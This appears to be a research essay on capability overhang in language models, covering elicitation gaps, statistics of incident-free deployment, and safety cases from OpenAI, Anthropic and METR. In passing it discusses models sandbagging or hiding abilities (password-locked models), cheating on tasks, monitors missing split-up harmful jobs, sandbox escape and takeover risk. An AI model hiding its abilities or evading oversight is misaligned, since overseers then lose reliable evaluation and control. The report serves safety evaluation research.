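The commenter mentioned earlier argues that reinforcement learning now draws out much of what is easy to reach, and suggests assuming that a model could do as well on messier tasks as on those it trained for. The commenter also guesses that very heavy use of inference compute might give a model the abilities of one released 6 to 12 months later, at a much higher cost. The experiments on further training partly support this view, since reinforcement learning lets a model do in one attempt what its base model managed only in many. They provide less evidence about tasks without a clear reward.

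Another commenter points to METR, which worked hard to raise models' scores on its own tasks and did better than many commercial products of the time. But it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better models. This is good evidence that better scaffolds alone would have revealed little extra ability on that kind of task. It is weaker evidence about the overhang as a whole, because some of those better models may have been the old base model with more training. If so, the old model had abilities that METR's methods could not reach. The commenter partly agrees, describing the arrival of reasoning models as a sign that developers had left a lot to gain from further training.

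A third objection comes from a commenter who has watched the models fail on difficult bugs and unfamiliar software, apparently because they reason poorly. The commenter asks for an example of something useful that current models could do with better elicitation. The author replies that people will know much more in three years, just as they know more now than three years ago. That is true, but it would be true whether the overhang were large or small. The commenter also notes that when a prompt is written for one task, some of the gain comes from the intelligence of the person who wrote it, not from the model.

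The overhang might also grow for reasons unrelated to competition. One commenter tentatively suggests that methods that work well on today's models may gradually become less effective on more advanced ones, even if no model deliberately hides its abilities. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is one case in which a standard method became less informative as models improved, though the cause was cheating and a shortage of long tasks.

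### Whether knowledge carries over

Once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it, so the model's undiscovered abilities can't help or harm the public. Those abilities matter mainly if newer models have them too. The effect of fast replacement therefore depends on how much of what people learn about one model applies to the next.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose new models add $a$ hidden abilities a month, and people find them at a rate $r$, as a share of those still hidden. If everything people learn carries over, the number of hidden abilities $U$ follows

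$$\frac{dU}{dt} = a - rU,$$

and settles at $a/r$. With ten new abilities a month and a rate of 10%, it settles at 100. The time between releases makes no difference to this result. The number grows only if new abilities arrive faster and people don't get correspondingly better at finding them.

If nothing carries over, people start again with each model. In the $T$ months before they move on, they find a share

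$$1 - e^{-rT}$$

of its hidden abilities. At the same rate of 10%, they would find about 70% in a year but only about 20% in 67 days.

The truth is somewhere between the two. The evidence suggests that general methods carry over well between models. Step-by-step prompting worked on several generations of models, and Huang and Yang's drafting and checking procedure raised the Olympiad scores of models from three companies. But new models may also do by default what older ones needed help to do. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem without a special prompt. A more elaborate scaffold also helped the newest Qwen model less on software repairs than it helped an older one.

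Detailed methods carry over less reliably to new models. On CORE-Bench, for example, the scaffold that suited Claude Opus 4.1 held back Opus 4.5. Long tasks may also be an exception to the trend towards better default performance, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often gain more from large token budgets. The gap is therefore probably shrinking on short, familiar tasks whose answers a program can check, but it may be growing on long ones, especially when evaluators keep token budgets fixed.

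### What would separate a growing gap from a stable one

A direct test would follow several generations of models for the same length of time after release. For model $m$, let $S_0(m)$ be the best score that anyone gets at release, and $S_{12}(m)$ the best score that anyone gets from the same model within 12 months. The later gain is

$$G(m) = S_{12}(m) - S_0(m).$$

Dividing this gain by the monthly improvement between new models would convert it to months of progress. If a model from 2025 rises from 40% to 52% over a year, and new releases add 2 points each month, the 12-point gain is worth six months. If the same calculation gave nine months for a model from 2026, the gap would appear to be growing.

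For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give each model the same budget and hours of work, because a newer model may otherwise gain more just from cheaper computation or from having more people study it. They would also need private tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement. Even then, the test would miss any ability that stayed hidden for the whole year, so a stable result would not rule out a large overhang.

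A LessWrong commenter proposes a quicker check: whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago, given the best elicitation now available, could match today's. If they could, much of the apparent progress between releases would be abilities the older models already had. The evidence is mixed. GPT-OSS-120b, a model from August 2025, found the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic announced eight months later, but there is little evidence that older models could exploit such flaws as well as Mythos Preview.

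Both tests need access to old models. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to superseded versions so that outsiders can repeat earlier evaluations. Anthropic could allow this with the weights it has preserved, perhaps by extending the arrangement it made for Opus 3. Researchers can already run both tests on models with public weights, which stay available to anyone who has downloaded them.

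## What a record of uneventful use can prove

Many people conclude that a model is fairly safe when it has served millions of people for months without a known disaster. This reasoning is sound for uses like those in the record. If people have used the model $n$ times and nobody has seen it cause serious harm, the chance of serious harm per similar use is low, and statistics can estimate how low. The estimate doesn't extend to other uses, and a capability overhang consists of what people could do with the model but haven't done, or have hardly done.

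### The rule of three

Suppose each use causes harm with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ harmless uses in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, we reject any value of $p$ that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

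Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* gives the example of a study of 100 people in which nobody has a certain reaction. Up to 3% of later patients could still have it.

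The limit is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, and the most likely risk may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits to be cautious can end up making worse decisions. A hospital that treats a 3% limit as the actual risk of a new anaesthetic might go back to an old one with a known risk of 2%, even if the new one is safer. The paper recommends starting from everything one already knows about the risk and updating on the record.

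### Ten million harmless conversations

Suppose people have had 10 million conversations with a model and none caused harm. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is then about 3 in 10 million. But if only 1 in 100,000 of those conversations used an expert scaffold and a large token budget, there were 100 of that kind, and the limit for them is about 3%.

The two limits agree as long as the mix of uses stays the same, because 3% of one conversation in 100,000 is 3 in 10 million. But if someone publishes the scaffold and 1% of the next 10 million conversations use it, there will be 100,000 expert conversations. A 3% risk would make 3,000 of them harmful, whereas the overall limit implies at most about three.

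More generally, if no kind of use becomes more than $k$ times as common as before, the overall risk rises at most $k$-fold. Here expert use became 1,000 times as common, so the limit rises from 3 in 10 million to 3 in 10,000. For a method that nobody has used, $n$ is zero and no finite $k$ satisfies this condition, so the record gives no limit. This is always the case for undiscovered capability.

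A clean record can also mean that nobody tried to do harm. The chance of harm per use is the chance that someone attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the 3/n limit applies to the product. If one conversation in a million involves an attempt to break into a bank, ten million conversations contain about ten attempts. Even if all ten failed, the success rate could still be 26%.

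### Harms that monitoring misses

So far the calculation assumes that someone notices every harm. If monitoring catches only a share $d$ of them, the chance of a record with no known harm is $(1-dp)^n$, and the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{dn}.$$

The last column below assumes that monitoring catches one harm in ten.

| Kind of use | Conversations | Limit if monitoring catches every harm | Limit if it catches one in ten |
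|---|---|---|---|
| All use | 10,000,000 | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 1 million |
| Expert scaffold, large budget | 100 | 3% | 30% |
| A method nobody has tried | 0 | None | None |

Measuring $d$ is hard because it requires a sample of harms found some other way. A developer can have its own staff misuse the model and count how often the monitor detects it, but staff will only use methods they know. The value of $d$ is probably lower for expert users, who can split a job into innocent-looking parts or do the last steps on their own computers. If the weights are public, the developer sees almost nothing of how the model is used.

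### What an overhang does to the assumptions

The 3/n limit assumes that future use resembles past use, which is the assumption an overhang weakens most. It also assumes that the system stays the same, that someone detects the harms, and that the trials are independent.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives an example from industrial software. A particular combination of inputs switches some programs into a maintenance mode, in which they give engineers useful information but stop doing their normal job. The supplier's record of past use probably contains no such episodes, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal operation. If a new customer's equipment sends that combination now and then, the program will keep failing, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the record. A prompt or scaffold that nobody has tried yet could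 have the same effect on a language model. The password-locked models described earlier were built to behave this way.

Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Taken literally, this requirement would make nearly every record useless, and they admit they can't see how anyone could demonstrate it for an operating system. The $k$-fold rule seems more practical for a chatbot because it allows small changes in the mix of inputs, though it still fails when a new method appears.

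A program's surroundings can change as well as its inputs. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a program whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A record of earlier use, however long, could not have revealed this unless someone had lost the GPS signal during that use.

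The second assumption, that the system stays the same, is doubtful even if the developer never changes the model. The system that can do harm includes the scaffold, tools and budget, which other people change all the time. Developers also replace their models every nine or ten weeks and adjust safeguards in between. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. It argues that the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards without trouble. On a strict reading, the count $n$ starts again with every new version. If the model is popular, the count for ordinary questions can recover in days, but the count for rare kinds of use takes much longer.

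The overhang has less effect on whether a monitor detects harm. A monitor that can recognise a stolen customer database should do so whichever prompt the thief used. But developers design monitors for the harms they expect, and a new ability may cause a harm that nobody is looking for.

An overhang undermines the assumption that trials are independent, because people copy each other. A method can be unknown for a year and then spread to thousands of users within a week of its publication, so harms would tend to come in clusters after a long quiet period. Past trials may also be less independent than they look. If the 100 expert conversations came from five teams, each using one scaffold, they may provide little more evidence than five independent trials. The approximation 3/n is too rough for five trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%.

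Independence also depends on whether the software carries anything over from one job to the next. Ladkin explains that the standard calculation suits software that returns to the same starting state after each job, as some protection systems in nuclear power stations do. A new chat without stored memories comes fairly close to that, but an agent that keeps notes from one week to the next does not, because an early mistake can affect everything it does later.

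### Results from aircraft and nuclear software

Engineers faced a similar problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft and industrial plants. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much failure-free running would justify such a claim. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without failure is

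$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Judging by that record alone, a model that has run for 1,000 hours without incident has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The same rule applies to longer periods, so an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without incident must first observe a billion.

People with good reasons to trust a program can start from a more favourable opinion. But Littlewood and Strigini show that when the target is a million hours, 1,000 hours of testing adds very little, so an observer essentially has to believe from the start that the program meets the target.

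Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long such tests would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight and calculated the expected time until the first failure:

| Copies under test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
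| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure per input, and noted that the problem becomes even harder if that chance varies.

Language models largely avoid this shortage of evidence because a developer runs a vast number of copies at once. If a service answers a billion requests in a day without harm, that record puts an upper limit of 3 in a billion on the chance of harm per request. Running many copies can also expose very rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. With 10,000 copies running, such a fault would cause an error about every six months.

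*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after 20 years, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts had therefore shifted to other questions, such as whether the software that judges the results would notice a failure. The same is largely true of language models. Ordinary use usually provides enough trials, so the strength of the evidence depends more on whether those trials are relevant and whether anyone would notice a harm.

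### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a company use a component that nobody has assessed under the standard if it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". The company needs recorded hours of use, a formal system for collecting failure data and separating dangerous failures from safe ones, a history of changes to the component's built-in software, and evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable.

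The rule of three gives the number of failure-free hours needed to support a claimed failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate that the strictest level in the standard, fewer than one failure per 100 million hours, requires 300 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 460 million for 99%. They add that every failure must have been detected, with no false alarms.

According to the automation company Omron's summary of the standard, a company must show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are still unlikely enough if the new conditions of use differ in any way from the old ones. It can claim credit only for the functions and interfaces that the evidence covers. Under these rules, a billion harmless chats would not count as evidence that a language model is safe as an agent with access to a company's network, because the agent uses different interfaces. The record also would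 not automatically apply to the model's next version.

Ladkin (2013) reported in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the German national committee considered these criteria for software inappropriate, and that many of the people who maintain the standard were dissatisfied with them in some way. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to the standard itself, very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate with statistical testing.

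### Estimating kinds of use nobody has seen

One can also ask how often people use a model in ways that do not appear in the record at all. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for questions like this while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a developer sorts its 10 million conversations by type of task and finds $N_1$ types that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation is of a new type is

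$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If 2,000 types occurred once, the chance is 2,000 in 10 million, or 0.02%.

If we remove one conversation at random from a record of $n$ conversations, its type will be missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The chance of this is $N_1/n$, where $N_1$ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. The next conversation should be about as likely to be of a new type.

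At that rate, up to about 2,000 of the next 10 million conversations would be of types the developer has never examined. Most would presumably be harmless, but the developer can't tell from the estimate which ones are not. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts conversations into types. If every programming task counts as one type, few types will occur only once, and the estimate will be low.

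The estimate holds only while the pattern of use stays the same, because the removed conversation came from that pattern. Ecologists use related methods. In the early 1940s, Alexander Steven Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in British Malaya for two years, wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. His records could help to predict what he would catch if he kept trapping the same way, but not what he would catch with a different trap or on another island. Similarly, a record of a model's use with one scaffold does not show what the model would do with a new one.

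### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Before release, a developer wants to predict from a small sample what will happen on a much larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test question by measuring how likely the question is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears. A question that the model nearly always refuses may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer.

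They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of questions increases. If $p_n$ is the probability for the riskiest question in about $n$, then $\ln(-\ln p_n)$ falls roughly in a straight line as $\ln n$ rises. In an invented example, the riskiest question in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, so the exponent's size has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 questions and 1.8 at 100,000, where the probability will be about 1.7%. Someone could thus have predicted a serious problem at 100,000 questions from a test of 1,000 in which nothing went wrong.

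Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance and fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in a small sample. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method gave falsely reassuring underestimates of the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

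The average error across settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a logarithmic scale), although nearly three quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the riskiest question would produce such an answer more than half the time.

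Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single answer per question can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models with public weights, without using tricks to bypass the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

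Another model judged the answers, and with so many samples, even a very accurate judge can inflate the success rate. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of the requests would seem to succeed from these errors alone. But the same judge found a success rate of only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, so most of Llama's 74% is probably real, unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers.

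Taking 10,000 samples per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They steer the model towards harmful answers, collect $k$ of its outputs and correct for the steering:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{steered}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth. The results matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

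Both methods help with rare events in a familiar pattern of use, but neither covers a change in that pattern. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their samples and drew the small and large sets from the same source. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, and a new scaffold changes much more than the wording.

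### What observed use covers better than tests

Even so, a record of use covers far more people and situations than any test. Jones and colleagues note that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of questions, while deployed models answer billions a day. The people asking include nurses, teenagers and professional criminals, who write in many languages and bring files and problems that no evaluator would have invented. Their use is the best available evidence of whether a model is safe in the way people currently use it, particularly when outside testers had only a few days with the model before release.

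Many users also look for new abilities. Within days of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's release, an outsider found that it could play chess, and an outside researcher nearly doubled a model's score on CORE-Bench by changing the scaffold. If thousands of skilled people with strong reasons to find a dangerous method have failed for a year, there is probably no easy one. The evidence is weaker for methods that need millions of dollars or restricted data, because few people have been able to try them. It is also weaker where successful attackers would keep quiet.

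In the telephone industry, running many copies of a system for a long time established a degree of reliability that testing could hardly have shown. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's switches, which contained complex software and reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Developers could learn more from their records by counting rare kinds of use separately. A company that logs token budgets and tools could report, for example, that it found no serious harm in 100,000 runs that each used more than 30 million tokens. If its monitoring caught half of such harms, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm in those runs would be 6 in 100,000. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic as well. The developer would track the riskiest request seen so far and estimate how much longer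 the model could run before a harmful answer became likely. New data would keep updating the forecast, so it would reflect gradual changes in how people use the model, but it might not reflect a sudden change in time.

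## How safety cases allow for abilities not yet seen

A developer can't test a model for an ability that nobody has thought of. Before release, it can argue that the model is far from being able to cause serious harm and that later discoveries are unlikely to close the gap. Until recently, developers justified releasing models mainly with such inability arguments, but a large overhang can make these arguments fail at several points.

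### The steps of an inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of the argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. A red team, people who play the part of attackers, lists ways to cause a catastrophe with the model. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that the model should pass if it could carry out one of those plans. The developer fine-tunes the model on these tasks and finds that it still fails. The developer must also show that the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will remain incapable while in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding plans as real attackers.

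*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an example safety case for cyberattacks. The threat is that a model could help a technical person with no security training attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles about finding and exploiting software flaws. Evaluators measure how well apprentices do on these puzzles with only web search, and claim that the model can't provide this level of help if non-experts using it score lower.

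The argument holds if

$$s + g + h < d.$$

Here $s$ is the measured score, $g$ is the elicitation gap at the time of the test, $h$ is what better methods will add while the model is in use, and $d$ is the score at which the danger begins. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the puzzles ($d$) and non-experts with the model solve 22% ($s$). The margin is 18 points, and the argument fails if $g + h$ reaches that. Most measured differences between scaffolds would fit within this margin, but the 36 points Claude Opus 4.5 gained on CORE-Bench would not.

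| Step | What the developer claims | How an overhang could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The red team has found the easiest ways to do serious harm | An undiscovered ability makes possible an attack that nobody listed |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails them can't carry out the attack | The model can do the attack by a route that the tasks don't test |
| Elicitation | The tests brought out what the attacker could bring out | The attacker has a better prompt, scaffold, budget or training set |
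| Margin | Later gains will be smaller than the remaining distance | A new method adds more than the developer allowed for |
| Conclusion | The model can't cause this harm while it is in use | Any of the failures above |

The template concentrates on the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This is doubtful because models' abilities are so uneven. OpenAI's agents, for example, did far better at checking training runs than at complex coding. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument built on capability red lines, but does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-future models.

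### How much elicitation is enough

How thoroughly evaluators need to elicit a model's abilities depends on the attacker they have in mind. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation when the attacker is a novice. For sophisticated attackers, the most demanding standard is to keep improving prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain and no known approach would predictably bring a large one. Even this can miss abilities, because people who find a better method may keep it secret, and a state may have training data that no evaluator can get, such as a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds to protect against both problems, so the margin has to cover what elicitation missed as well as future gains.

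Clymer and colleagues consider a model's failure after fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best available evidence that it lacks an ability. They acknowledge that this test can miss an ability if the model would do the task differently from the people who demonstrated it. In experiments with password-locked models, fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model also often left much of the hidden ability unrecovered. As models overtake the experts who write the demonstrations, failure after fine-tuning will probably become weaker evidence of inability.

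Evaluators also sometimes fall short of what is already feasible. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several attempts. Researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting more than two years earlier. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, and began to track such omissions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because more frequent testing could lead to rushed work.

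### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, or in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers similar dangers but sets no fixed tests. It recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, but commits Anthropic to somewhat less if it acts alone. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) instead committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

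| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | What the expected attacker could get, with "the best presently-available scaffolds", the highest settings and almost no refusals | No fixed amount, but risk reports must give the evaluations and their results |
| Safety margin | No fixed size, but OpenAI takes the uncertainty into account | No fixed size |
| Retesting after release | Reassessment "as needed", and a new review after a significant change in how OpenAI offers the model | A risk report on all public models every three to six months, and an extra analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable |
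| Deployment records | Important for existing risks, but not enough for new kinds of harm | Allowed as other evidence, with no rule on how much they count |

OpenAI acknowledges the overhang most directly. It regards a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. But it doesn't say how much to add to the measured score. Its list of events that trigger a new review includes new features, fine-tuning access and the release of weights, all of which OpenAI controls. If an outsider publishes a much better scaffold, OpenAI has promised only to reassess as needed.

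Anthropic's fixed schedule handles that case better, because each report covers every public model, including old ones. The delay could still be as long as six months, and Anthropic currently releases two or three new leading models in that time. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service.

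Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic then replaced both figures with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further research would improve results, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. The old buffer may have left little margin. If it referred to training compute, one technique with a compute-equivalent gain above 5 would have used up most of it, and Davidson and colleagues had estimated gains of that size for most of the techniques they surveyed.

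Without a number, outsiders find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has allowed enough for abilities not yet seen. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic must seek an outside review if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

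The European Union's standard of 20 working days for most evaluations can reduce the gap $g$ at release but not later gains $h$. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under EU and Californian law that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, those it uses only internally. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that recent progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk, and AISI offers to help the industry develop better ones.

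### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that reasons from an earlier model to its successor. METR considered two dangers. An AI system might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or it might acquire and defend the resources to run without human control. METR had already found that GPT-5, and small improvements on it, were very unlikely to do either. Its argument about the new model went roughly as follows:

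1. The new model is a small step from GPT-5. Its time horizon at 50% success was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and other benchmarks and METR's own impressions agreed.
2. The tests did not badly underestimate it. METR allowed 32 million tokens per task and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's own.
3. Models built over the next six months will probably stay below 20 hours. Extending the past trend gave a high-end estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR used 20 hours as a more cautious limit.
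4. A 20-hour horizon is not enough for either danger. Such a model would still fail half of the tasks of that length, and agents usually do worse in real work than on benchmarks.

METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover was very low unless progress broke sharply from the trend. It measured time horizons in its tests. Because the step up from earlier models was small, METR could also rely on what people had learned from using GPT-5 and the models before it, which it could not have discovered itself in a two-week evaluation.

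If some untried method tripled the time horizon of both models, GPT-5's would be almost 7 hours and its successor's about 8. METR would still be right that the step between them was small. But the high-end forecast for April 2026 would rise from about 13 hours to 40, twice METR's limit. An overhang of 1.5 times would be enough to bring that forecast to the limit. Models that exceeded the limit would no longer be covered by METR's argument, but they would not necessarily be dangerous, because METR considers even 20 hours too short for a catastrophe. If the new method helped the successor more than it helped GPT-5, the step between them would also be larger than it looked.

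METR's checks make a large overhang from more tokens or familiar scaffolds less likely, although it could not compare scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed this was true without verifying it. Even if true, the assurance covers only methods OpenAI knew about, so it does not rule out undiscovered capability. The trend in time horizons gives some further protection, because past horizons already reflect gradual improvements in elicitation.

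METR would have had trouble measuring a much longer horizon. A hypothetical agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven faulty tasks. If METR had counted successful cheating and left out the faulty tasks, its estimate for the new model would have been 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. The top of that interval is already close to the limit that METR expected models to stay below six months later.

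Small steps can also add up to a large one. Five successive increases of 50% make a time horizon about 7.6 times as long, though each model looks much like the last. METR's fixed limit of 20 hours guards against this, provided the measurements are sound. METR's GPT-5 report defined a small step as one no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR now prefers to define future steps by time or compute, because a definition based on the resulting ability risks circular reasoning.

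### Uneventful use as evidence

As evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had probably not underperformed on purpose, METR also notes that it knew of no incident in which similar earlier systems had tried to hide their general programming or machine-learning abilities. This is weak evidence, because people rarely notice such behaviour. A user who gets a poor program will usually assume that the model couldn't write a better one. The evidence also comes from earlier models, so it applies to the new one only if they are similar in this respect.

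METR treats the record as one piece of evidence among several and admits that its case is weaker than it would like. Its own search for deliberate underperformance is easier to interpret. METR checked 51 transcripts with an automated monitor and human review, and found no signs of it. In other tests, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If it caught real ones equally well, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of deliberate underperformance would be about 7% of runs.

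METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability, an assumption that relies more heavily on experience of how models perform in use. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and METR's early-2025 study of experienced open-source developers had found little or no productivity gain from AI. But poor use can also cause disappointing results, as it did when doctors used GPT-4, and people may learn to use a model better after its release. OpenAI's later research records give METR's assumption some support, since even expert users with large budgets saw many failures. The assumption was reasonable in 2025, but evaluators need to recheck it as people become more skilled.

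In 2024, Goemans and colleagues noted that earlier language models had not led to new kinds of cyberattack, but did not treat this as proof of safety. Their safety case template also requires monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. OpenAI takes a similar view of its deployment records, adding that new risks may require safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Records can also change quickly. By August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that models had accessed real organisations during evaluations.

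### When developers can no longer claim inability

Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved, because a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry; only AI self-improvement was below that level. A month later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra.

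Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automating AI research, but this was increasingly difficult to establish, and the conclusion relied more on subjective judgement than Anthropic wanted.

A developer in this position can argue instead that its safeguards would prevent harm, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, is organised around such safeguards, including sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. An overhang still matters, because the developer has to show that neither the users nor the model can get round the safeguards. A scaffold that makes a model better at breaking into a bank might also make it better at escaping a sandbox.

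OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents during training as well, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of ability and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### Remedies and their costs

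Better testing reduces the elicitation gap at release. It can't remove the need for a margin, because some methods will remain unknown.

Publishing scores at several token budgets is probably the cheapest improvement, and becomes expensive only for very long runs. The main objection is that the scores at different budgets all come from one scaffold, so they can show that a model needed more tokens but not that it needed a tool the scaffold lacked.

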